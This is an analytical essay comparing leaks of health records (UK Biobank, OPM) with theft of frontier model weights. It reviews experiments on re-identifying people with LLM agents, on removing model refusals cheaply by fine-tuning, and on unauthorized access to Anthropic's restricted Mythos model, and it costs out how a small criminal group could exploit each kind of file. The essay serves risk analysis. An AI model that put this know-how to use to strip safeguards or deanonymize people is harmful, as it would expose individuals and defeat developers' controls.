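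People also obtained someone else's access to a frontier model that month. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organisations could use it for defensive work, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement.

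One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The others used that person's credentials, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. They guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic had named earlier ones, some of which had come out in a leak from Mercor, an AI training company. They gave Bloomberg a live demonstration and reportedly used Mythos only for harmless tasks.

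Anthropic later gave an account with different details in a risk report of August 2026, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises. The company said a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block dangerous requests about biology. An outsider tipped Anthropic off in April, and the company contained the access within 90 minutes. This is very probably the same incident, because the month, the model and the contractors all match, although the press reported a guessed address and Anthropic reported a flaw and a key. Anthropic stated that nobody took model weights.

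At both UK Biobank and Anthropic, somebody used access that had been approved for another person, and the organisation learned of it from an outsider. The results differed because UK Biobank's platform gave the user the records themselves, tools to alter them and a way to download the result, while the Mythos interface only returned answers to requests. The weights stayed on servers that the group is not known to have reached. Once Anthropic had cut off the access, the group could no longer use the model, but it kept whatever Mythos had produced. That output was apparently trivial, but a criminal could have spent the same two weeks collecting software flaws to exploit later.

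The forum group's case does not show that an enclave for weights would have held, because the group could only query the model. An evaluator with de facto white-box access has to run programs on the weights and take the results away, which is much closer to what UK Biobank's users could do. A dishonest evaluator might try the same trick by passing off a slice of the weights as a result, though the size of the full file would be a serious obstacle. UK Biobank's own losses are weak evidence that size helps protect data. The records known to have left its platform in April were tables, and there is no sign that anyone took the study's genome sequences, which run to petabytes. But the sellers may just have thought that tables would find more buyers.

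### A state's theft of personal records

The best-documented theft of personal records on behalf of a state was at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce and at the time ran most of its background checks. *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by majority staff of the House of Representatives' oversight committee, describes the theft. In May 2014 an intruder entered the network with a password belonging to KeyPoint, a background-check contractor. OPM overlooked this intruder while expelling another, whom it had known about since March. Over the next ten months the second intruder copied background-check files, then personnel records, then fingerprints. OPM's staff discovered the theft in April 2015, when they noticed traffic to a web address that imitated one of the agency's own.

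The background-check files covered 21.5 million people. Most had applied for a check, and the other 1.8 million were mainly applicants' partners. Applicants for a security clearance answer a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign friends, debts, drug use and psychiatric treatment. Their answers would be very useful to an intelligence service that wanted to recruit or blackmail an official. The intruder also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who can't change them as they could a password.

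In June 2015, James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect in the theft, and in 2020 Attorney General William Barr listed it among China's operations. The Chinese government denied responsibility.

There is less evidence about what China did with the files. The clearest consequence on record is that the CIA recalled a number of officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution, as Nakashima and Goldman (2015) reported in *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*. OPM's files included the State Department's staff but not CIA officers, because the CIA keeps its own personnel files. Anyone who compared the stolen files with a list of embassy employees could look for supposed diplomats with no record, and suspect them of being spies.

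Former US officials told Dorfman (2020), for *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, that from about 2013 Chinese intelligence was combining stolen datasets to quickly identify undercover CIA officers as they arrived in other countries. The claim is plausible, but the sources are anonymous. The House report dates the OPM thefts to 2014, so OPM's files can't explain the earlier cases, although they may have helped with later ones.

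The recalled officers are an exception to the rule that a leaked record hurts the person it describes, because their absence from the file put them at risk. Unlike the loan applicant in the EDPB's example, they faced exposure as individuals. With enough records, a file about people can also work almost like a tool, in this case for detecting another country's spies.

### Closed frontier models

By early December 2026 no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. LLaMA and miqu don't count, because Meta and Mistral had given out the copies that leaked. Several intruders have got into developers' systems or offices, but in each case the company has said the weights were safe.

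The earliest of these intrusions took place at OpenAI in 2023. According to *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* (Metz, 2024), a hacker entered an internal forum and copied employees' discussions of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

Two more incidents followed in October 2026. An OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights and that the engineer pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the device was much better suited to picking up techniques and plans than to stealing a terabyte of model weights. The experts in RAND's study pointed out that techniques and plans can leak through conversation.

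Later that month it emerged that Cathedral, a security start-up, had used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agent reached meeting notes, internal messages and details of pay and job offers, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic closed the access the same day. Anthropic said nobody had reached source code or model weights.

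Cathedral's researchers obtained confidential records about Anthropic's staff and applicants. This fits the expectation that records are harder to guard than weights. Personnel staff must be able to open salary details from an ordinary office computer, while weights only have to be on the machines that train and run the model. But one incident is weak evidence, and Cathedral's agent may never have tried to find the weights.

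The assurances about weights also come from the companies that would suffer most from admitting a loss. They may still be true, and a careful company can check by comparing its access logs with the amount of data that left its network. But "no sign of access" means only that investigators found none, so its value depends on how much of the activity they could observe.

### Thefts that nobody notices

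Both known leaks of weights came to light because the leaker published the file. A state that stole a frontier model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, since publication would give the model to its rivals and prompt the developer to look for the security flaw. Leaks by careless or boastful people are therefore much more likely to enter the public record than thefts by intelligence services.

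Owners of personal records have often been slow to notice thefts too. An intruder was in OPM's network for 11 months, during a period when the agency was hunting for another one. UK Biobank had hired a firm to monitor the internet for its data, but the independent expert who reviewed the April incident noted that none of the study's controls had flagged any of the Xianyu listings. Without the anonymous email, the study might never have found out. The company that runs the study's research platform checks for unusual downloads only after they have happened. The study has since begun reviewing access logs going back to mid-2024, which may be incomplete.

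The older downloads are a larger gap in UK Biobank's oversight. About 700 institutions whose agreements have expired have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. Most have probably just neglected the paperwork, but UK Biobank can't tell from its own systems which of those copies still exist or who has used them.

Owners don't always disclose the breaches they know about. OpenAI told its employees and board about the 2023 intrusion into its forum but didn't announce it publicly, and Metz's article appeared more than a year later. Any count of incidents made in the meantime would have left it out. A similar delay could hide a theft of weights in 2026.

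David Lindner of the firm Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get into Mythos, China must already have done so. He had a sensible reason to think access was loose, because thousands of people at the approved companies could probably use the model. But he offered no evidence of a Chinese intrusion, and access to the model's interface would not have given China the weights.

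Since no theft of weights has been confirmed, it is reasonable to conclude that such thefts have not been common. Frontier models have been valuable for several years, many people have worked with them, and thefts can come to light through defectors, arrests or boasting. But this evidence is much too weak to rule out a theft by a capable state.

### Harm that nobody traces

Tracing harm to a leak is difficult even when the leak is public. In 2018 US prosecutors announced that two people had used the identities of victims of the OPM breach to take out fraudulent loans from a credit union. The Justice Department soon backed away from the link, which had looked like the first proven criminal use of the stolen files. Many of the people defrauded were in OPM's files, but they also had employers and locations in common, so the fraudsters could have got their details elsewhere.

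The files covered 21.5 million people, so many of them were bound to suffer identity theft for unrelated reasons. To show that the leak caused a fraud, an investigator would need evidence that the fraud used something found only in the leaked files, such as a misspelt address or an invented person planted there to trace leaks.

Other misuse of records leaves no evidence to investigate. If a neighbour recognises the vet in a leaked table and tells people in Lower Marl about her depression, she may notice that some clients have become distant but never learn why. An employer who turns her down because of the table has no reason to say so. UK Biobank says it knows of no case in 14 years in which someone was identified against their will. There may have been none, or a few that nobody reported. UK Biobank's committee concedes that studies of re-identification risk lack hard evidence and has recommended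 commissioning more.

Stolen weights are harder to trace than leaked records in one respect. Somebody might recognise the contents of a leaked record, but a fraudulent email written by a model is ordinary text, and usually does not show which model wrote it, let alone which copy. Tracing LLaMA became harder still in July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download. An investigator who found a Llama model on a fraudster's computer could identify its version by comparing the weights, but most victims only see the email.

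The absence of documented victims therefore suggests that large-scale exploitation of the UK Biobank records is unlikely, because thousands of people receiving blackmail letters about their diagnoses would probably have gone to the police. For LLaMA and miqu, it is weak evidence about whether they were used for small crimes, but it does suggest that neither model enabled a catastrophe. That is unsurprising, because both were weaker than models that anyone could later download.

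## Experiments on what the holder of a leaked file can do

Few victims of either kind of leak are known, partly because the harm is hard to trace. Experiments avoid this problem because a researcher who plays the thief can check the results. Experiments on records mostly measure how many people a thief could name. Experiments on weights measure how cheaply a thief could remove a model's refusals, and whether a model without safeguards helps anybody do harm.

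### Putting names to records

In the best-known re-identification, from the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's hospital record in a set of insurance claims for 135,000 patients. A state agency, the Group Insurance Commission, had released the claims without names or addresses. Sweeney matched them to the Cambridge voter list, which cost $20, using date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. She later estimated that those three facts single out 87% of Americans. *An Approach to Reducing Information Loss and Achieving Diversity of Sensitive Attributes* cites both her figure and a 2006 estimate of 63%. By either estimate, removing names does little to protect most people if the other details stay exact.

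*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) covers 14 successful attacks made up to 2010. On average, the attackers identified the people behind 26% of the records, or 34% for health data. These averages are nearly useless because the 95% confidence interval for health data runs from 0 to 74% and small files dominate. In one court case an expert identified 18 of 20 cancer patients, but no attack on a large file identified a high proportion of the people in it.

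In 12 of the 14 cases, the data owner had not followed a recognised standard for de-identification. The main US standard, Safe Harbor, requires the owner to remove 18 kinds of detail, including names, full dates and most places smaller than a state. Researchers tried to identify the people in 15,000 health records that met this standard, and correctly named two. The vet from Lower Marl would be much safer under Safe Harbor, because the survey office would have to delete her district.

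However, a single test is little support for any standard, and El Emam and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from the evidence whether de-identification works. Their review excluded genetic data. They also pointed out that researchers have little reason to publish failed attacks and that criminals have no reason to publish successful attacks.

### Why a success rate does not transfer

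Much of the variation comes from the size of the crowd. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, define an attack's "correctness", written κ, as the share of people it identifies correctly. If four people in a file look the same to the attacker, a guess about any of them has a one-in-four chance of being right. Averaging that chance over everyone gives

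κ = (1/n) × (1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + … + 1/kₙ)

where n is the number of people in the file and kᵢ is the number, including person i, who share the facts the attacker knows about person i. In a file of five people, of whom one is unique and four look alike, κ is (1 + 4 × ¼) / 5, or 40%.

A larger file contains more lookalikes, so κ falls. In one of the paper's examples, an attack succeeds on 99% of people in a file of 100 and 80% in a file of 1,000, and is forecast to succeed on about 21% in a file of 10,000. The researchers tested their forecasting method on 476 sets of measurements, and its typical error was about five percentage points for files ten times larger than those already measured. A 99% success rate in a small study therefore doesn't show how well an attack would work on a larger file unless someone has also measured how fast the rate falls as the file grows.

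*Expanding the attack surface* found that the accuracy of identifying people from their location histories or grocery purchases declined only slowly as the number of people grew, presumably because few people share a whole pattern of movements or shopping. Matching genomes to photographs of faces is much harder. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* reports fairly low success even when the researchers used people's actual physical traits instead of predicting them from the photograph.

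The number of people a scan could belong to also depends on what the attacker already knows. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* takes an experiment that identified people among 157 brain scans and examines how well the method would work in the Pittsburgh area. An attacker who knows only that a scan belongs to an adult aged 20 to 49 has 865,000 candidates. One who knows it belongs to a Black woman aged 25 to 29 has 6,500, so an average understates the risk to members of small groups.

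*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) presents a statistical model that estimates how likely a particular match between a person and a record is to be correct, even when most of the population is missing from the file. This answers an argument data owners sometimes make, that an attacker can never be sure a match is the right person because the file covers only a sample of the population. An attacker could use such a model to pick out the matches most likely to be correct.

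A protective tool's success rate on one dataset is just as poor a guide to its success on another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a program trained to find names in one collection of clinical notes. On nursing notes from another source, it found 39% of the names, while simple dictionary-based tools found 97%. A hospital that relied on the program's original test score could have released most of its patients' names.

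A hospital can test each document before release instead of relying on averages taken from elsewhere. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes a method in which a simulated attacker lists the people a document might describe, making the list long enough to include the real patient with a chosen level of confidence. If the list is too short, with only three names for example, the hospital withholds the document or removes more detail. The paper compares this method with guidance from Ontario's privacy commissioner, which uses a risk threshold of 0.09, or about one chance in eleven.

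### Language models as investigators

Matching used to require either two tables with the same columns or hours of a skilled investigator's time. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do the investigator's job. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and usernames, then gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

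Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that those users were easy targets, since people who link to their own LinkedIn page are not trying to stay anonymous. The team also tried transcripts of interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to correctly name nine of the 33 scientists who had described their past research, though nobody could fully verify the matches. The team then built a more controlled method and set it so that 99% of its matches were correct. It found 45% of the links between Hacker News and LinkedIn accounts, but under 3% of the links between the accounts of people who discussed films in different Reddit communities.

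Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, found an even larger gap between artificial and real interviews. They generated 822 artificial interview transcripts from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so the right answers were known. The five best set-ups correctly identified the people behind 47% to 48% of these transcripts. On 1,250 real interviews, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Some correct guesses may have gone unverified, but much of the gap probably reflects a difference between the samples, since everyone behind the artificial transcripts had a public web page.

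Two findings from this work would help a blackmailer more than a high average accuracy would. First, the models' confidence ratings were a good guide to which guesses were right. Wen and Li found that, for the six strongest set-ups with web search, between 18% and 45% of all guesses were right, compared with between 89% and 97% of those a model had marked as high-confidence. Second, hiding the names of people, places and organisations did little to prevent identification. At least one model still succeeded on 85% of a sample of transcripts that models had identified before. Instructions to protect privacy worked better, but a thief would leave them out. Two of the five best set-ups used open-weight models, which a thief can run without any developer watching.

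These experiments used prose, which is full of clues that someone can look up with a search engine. A table of blood counts and diagnoses has far fewer, so the rates apply more directly to interviews and clinical notes than to the vet's survey record. The low cost of searching for matching information also applies to tables. This low cost supports an older criticism in *Not fit for Purpose* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, 2020) that the Five Safes framework treats disclosure risk as fixed and does not require anyone to reassess it. An office may have released a file safely when each attempt to identify someone took an investigator a day, but the same file is riskier when an attempt costs $4.

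In its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), UK Biobank's committee concedes that hard evidence on this risk is lacking and complains that researchers measure the risk in too many different ways. The committee calls for a statistical analysis that takes account of rare diseases, remote postcodes, participants' social media habits and new AI models, including Mythos. The complaint is fair. The Guardian's match of one volunteer proved that re-identification was possible, but one match does not show how often such attempts would succeed, and none of the experiments described here attacked a full-size file resembling UK Biobank's.

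### Removing a model's refusals

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its refusals. Researchers have measured the cost of doing this on models that anyone can download, and someone with a stolen closed model would be in the same technical position.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which surveys earlier work, reports that a team undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing. It also reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so an honest researcher who adapts a model to medical notes may weaken them by accident. Researchers have also removed the refusals of a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service. An evaluator allowed to fine-tune a model inside an enclave could therefore do the same, although the altered model would stay on the developer's machines.

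Many researchers have tried to build models that resist this kind of tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 that other teams had hardened against it. Each model was attacked with nine kinds of tampering, with 40 attempts for each pairing of model and method. A standard test scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if it left the model nearly as capable as before, with a drop of no more than a tenth on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

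All 21 models failed, including the hardened ones, each scoring above 0.74 after the most effective attack. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that inventors of defences often reported that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while the best result in independent tests was several hundred steps.

The benchmark's scoring does not check whether the advice would work, so a convincing answer may still be wrong. Most of the models had eight billion weights or fewer, although the researchers also tested models of 32 and 70 billion. The results give no reason to think a frontier model would resist better, but nobody outside the leading companies can test one. The study also focused on refusals and left out models whose developers had kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data. That approach may be harder to undo, though Evo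 2 regained some of its missing ability with viruses after researchers fine-tuned it on relevant sequences.

Companies run the separate filters for their closed models on their own servers. A thief who copies only the weights does not get those filters and can remove the refusals trained into the model at little cost.

### Novices in a laboratory

A model that answers every question is dangerous only if the answers help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, is the best test of this in biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. A random half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest had only the internet. The models ran without their safety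 filters, as a stolen copy would.

The tasks followed the main steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce virus particles. Staff told them the goals but gave no instructions, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better at keeping cells alive (69% succeeded, against 55%) and got further through most of the procedures before giving up. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range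 was 0.74 to 2.6, where a value below 1 would mean that models reduced the chance of success.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large improvement than against a modest one.

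How far the trial's result applies to later models depends on why the participants failed. The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and better models should make fewer of these mistakes. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology tools, released since the trial, that already make fewer. The participants also struggled with work that has to be learned through practice, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Better written answers are less likely to solve that problem. Using the models well also took skill, and two-fifths of the participants who had them never uploaded a picture.

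By December 2026 developers had replaced every model in the trial with much stronger ones, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for frontier models. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn beginners into virologists in eight weeks, but only weak evidence about a model stolen in late 2026. It has almost no bearing on trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and already have the manual skills. In one respect, though, the trial was easier than a real attempt, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real group would have to obtain.

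### Attackers and cheap open models

Hacking requires no laboratory work, since a model can write and run the code itself, and the evidence from real attacks is accordingly more worrying. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

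This does not contradict the laboratory trial, because the attackers were using models more than a year newer, on a task done entirely on computers, and many of them probably knew how to hack already. The NCSC's report also has no control group. Some of these people would have attacked somebody anyway, so the rise does not measure how much of the damage AI caused.

The attackers in the report did not need stolen frontier weights, because open models were good enough for attacks on poorly defended networks. Hossain and colleagues put the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones. For most criminals, a stolen model would therefore add only its advantage over the free ones, as miqu did. That advantage could still matter a great deal to someone attacking a well-defended target.

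### What a small criminal group would need

In this thought experiment, four people who want to make money have just been handed one of the two files, so the difficulty of stealing it does not matter.

Suppose first that the group has a health dataset like the one on sale in April 2026. According to UK Biobank's description, quoted in medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026), those data cover sex, age, month and year of birth, the date of a visit to an assessment centre, medical history, mental health and lifestyle. The group could open the tables on an ordinary computer, but it would lack names and the outside information needed to find them.

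The group could start from people it knows about, as the Guardian did. But fewer than one UK resident in a hundred takes part in UK Biobank, so most of the people it looked for would not be there, and an apparent match might be a stranger with the same birth month and the same operation. Alternatively, it could pay for an AI agent to investigate 1,000 records, at the $1 to $4 each that Lermen and colleagues spent. The yield would depend enormously on which experiment the file resembled:

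| If the success rate matched | People named per 1,000 attempts | Cost per person named |
|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues' Hacker News users (67%) | About 670 | $1.50 to $6 |
| Wen and Li's real interviews (3.4%) | 34 | $29 to $118 |
| The health records that met Safe Harbor (2 in 15,000) | Fewer than one | $7,500 to $30,000 |

The last row is only a rough illustration, because the attack on those records did not use an AI agent. Data with a month of birth and dates of visits would not meet Safe Harbor, so the group could hope to do better than the last row, but no experiment has measured by how much. It would then have to find people with a diagnosis they wanted to hide and enough money to pay. Someone who already holds a list to match against the data is in a better position. El Emam and colleagues repeat an anecdote about a banker who, without special software, used details from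 loan applications to find his own borrowers in a cancer registry.

Now suppose the group instead has the weights of a frontier model, again assumed to have a trillion weights at one byte each, or one terabyte. To run at a useful speed, the whole model has to fit in the memory of specialised chips. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, just enough for the weights and some working space. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour per chip, the server costs $32 an hour, or about $23,000 for 30 days. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the cost, with some loss of quality, and a model with several trillion weights would cost several times more.

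Removing the refusals adds little to the total. If the cost of removing them rises in proportion to the number of weights, the $200 for Llama 2 becomes about $3,000. The group also needs somebody who has run large models before, and this person is likely to be harder to find than the money. They may have to write software for a design that outsiders have never seen.

| What the group needs | Health dataset | Frontier model |
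|---|---|---|
| Money | Little to begin with, then a few dollars per attempt | Perhaps $26,000 for the first month, plus wages |
| Hardware | A laptop | A rented server with eight high-end chips, or more |
| Skill | Basic data handling, then blackmail or fraud | Running large models, then hacking or fraud |
| Extra data | Facts that link records to named people | A list of targets, but nothing about the people in any file |
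| Main obstacle | Finding people who are in the file and would pay | Earning more than a free open model would |

A state could easily afford a sum that would stretch this group. The sum is also small compared with what a successful ransom can bring in, so hardware costs alone would not stop a determined group from using stolen weights. The availability of free models is a better deterrent, because for ordinary fraud the group could run a smaller open model for much less money and get most of the benefit. The stolen model would pay for itself if it could break into a network that open models could not, and one such success might cover the rent for years.

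## Measurements of whether a leak can be undone and how long it matters

A developer can't send a corrective update to a leaked copy of a model's weights, and the owner of leaked records can't correct them either. Whoever holds the weights can keep running them, but the records may stay valuable for longer. A fair comparison has to measure whether owners can recall copies, how widely the copies spread, and how long they stay valuable.

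### Taking down copies

Under its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, UK Biobank checks these sites daily and has any participants' data removed by asking the researcher or sending a legal notice. UK Biobank says its first scan covers every file's whole history as well as its current version. This is necessary because Git, the software behind GitHub, keeps old versions, so a table that a researcher has deleted may still be accessible. The notices rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law. By April 2026, *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub* had counted 110 notices, covering 197 repositories by 170 developers.

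A takedown notice removes a file from GitHub but not from the computers of people who have already copied it. The UK Biobank committee acknowledges that others can copy such files without UK Biobank knowing. Among the sites it has to watch, it also names Software Heritage, an archive that copies public code to preserve it.

The Xianyu listings took about a week to remove. By 17 April, three days after the anonymous email, UK Biobank had written to three Chinese institutions and to Alibaba. On 20 April it asked the British government for help. By the next morning the listings it had reported were gone, but new ones had appeared. Alibaba removed those too and set up automatic searches for more. The committee credits both the British and Chinese governments for their help.

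The listings were only advertisements, so taking them down did not remove the files. UK Biobank had to rely on the hospitals for that. At Tongji Hospital, the lead researcher reported that every storage device used by the temporary employee had been inspected, with no other UK Biobank data found. At the Second Xiangya Hospital, a registered researcher confirmed only that the person responsible had been required to delete the data. Tongji's inspection is better evidence than Xiangya's deletion order, but neither would reveal a memory stick that nobody mentioned. In another anonymous tip on 25 April, someone accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis, of using participants' records. UK Biobank could not conclusively link the sample it received to any project.

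Developers have been no more successful at undoing leaks of weights. The 4chan link to LLaMA was a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central copy to remove. It did send GitHub a takedown notice in March 2023 for a script that helped people download the model. Mistral doesn't seem to have tried to get miqu removed. Its chief executive commented under the model on Hugging Face, suggesting that the poster might consider giving credit.

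A developer that withdraws published weights within a day may still be too late to stop them spreading. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published the weights of WizardLM-2, then withdrew them almost at once because it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the files and soon put them back online. The case shows how little time a developer has to withdraw weights, but it doesn't test what a determined legal campaign could do, because the licence allowed people to repost the files.

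Takedowns are still worth doing because they reduce the number of people who come across a file. They may work slightly better on weights than on research data, because few sites will host a terabyte for free and an exact copy is easy to recognise. But for both kinds of file, takedowns can't show that no copies remain.

Owners have far more control over unauthorised use because they can revoke access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. UK Biobank stopped further exports by closing its platform nine days after the first email, but it could not take back the tables people had already exported.

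### How far copies spread

The number of copies depends heavily on what the first holder wants. Whoever posted LLaMA wanted everyone to have it, but an intelligence service that stole a frontier model would probably keep it on a few guarded machines, so a small number of copies would not be reassuring.

Models released on purpose give some idea of how quickly popular weights can spread. Meta said in December 2024 that people had downloaded its Llama models and their derivatives more than 650 million times, and that Hugging Face held over 85,000 derivatives. The number of people with copies is much smaller, since one user can account for many downloads. A leaked model might not spread as far, because businesses have good legal reasons to avoid it. Hobbyists are less hesitant, and they merged and fine-tuned the leaked model miqu into new models, including one called Midnight Miqu. A search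 for exact copies of miqu would miss these models because their weights differ from those of the leaked file.

UK Biobank's records had spread widely before anyone offered them for sale, because the study had sent them out. In April 2026, about 1,200 projects that had downloaded data were still running and had until April 2027 to finish and confirm they had deleted it. About 200 institutions also had exemptions from the ban on downloads. These copies were legitimate, but records could leak from any of them.

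Leaked records have derivatives too. The PHG Foundation points out that people can copy leaked data and combine it with other data, and a merged table may no longer look like the original. The UK Biobank committee also mentions AI models trained on participants' records. These models may have memorised some of the records, and deleting the original table would not change the models.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

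A stolen frontier model gives its holder an advantage only until an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can do the same things. Several groups have estimated how long that takes by comparing closed and open-weight models.

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one index of general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months. This criterion is lenient, because Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on resampled test results and counts the open model as level if it comes out ahead in just 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

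Others have used simpler methods. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis to find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as each open one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved.

General ability may be a poor guide to dangerous ability, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking directly. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports on two open models, the stronger of which was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take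 a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Epoch AI has since compiled a separate index for hacking and summarises the result in *Open-weight models*.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
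| Epoch AI | May | Best available each day | General | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb | June | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 (93 days) |
| Raschka | December | Amazon Ergo | General | About 6 (177 days) |

The estimates are surprisingly close, given how different their methods were, but they don't show a clear trend. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability had widened from an earlier average of three months. Both changes are small enough that a single strong release could reverse them.

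The gap is probably longer for a thief than the table suggests. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, so someone who stole one would start further ahead.

All these figures also give the age of the closed models that open ones have matched, which isn't the same as the time open models will take to match today's best. In yaroslavvb's figures, GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had already reached 60. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for hacking at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models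 will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

A rough forecast is still possible. On Epoch AI's index the best closed models were on average 8 points ahead of the best open ones, and the closed frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Suppose that a thief steals the best closed model on the day of its release and that open models improve at the same 14 points a year. After t months, the stolen model's lead in points is

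lead = 8 − (14/12) × t

The lead falls to 4.5 points after three months and disappears after about seven, close to the six months Epoch AI found with its stricter rule. A thief who steals a four-month-old model has about three months of advantage left.

The stolen model can write the same fraudulent emails and find the same kinds of software flaw eight months after the theft as it could in the first month, but by then a free model can too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, as capable of much of the coding work that had made Anthropic's closed models so profitable. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. If that still holds, the four criminals with the rented server could get similar results a year later from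 a gaming computer.

### How long a record stays true

The vet's income will soon be out of date, but the record that she was diagnosed with depression will stay accurate even if she recovers. Digital Health reported that a birth date and an operation identified the Guardian's volunteer. Those facts will never change, so the same match would work in 2046.

Genetic data stays sensitive even longer, and people can't replace their genome. About 57,000 UK Biobank participants have died since joining the study. Nobody can blackmail them now, but an insurer could still learn something about their children from their DNA.

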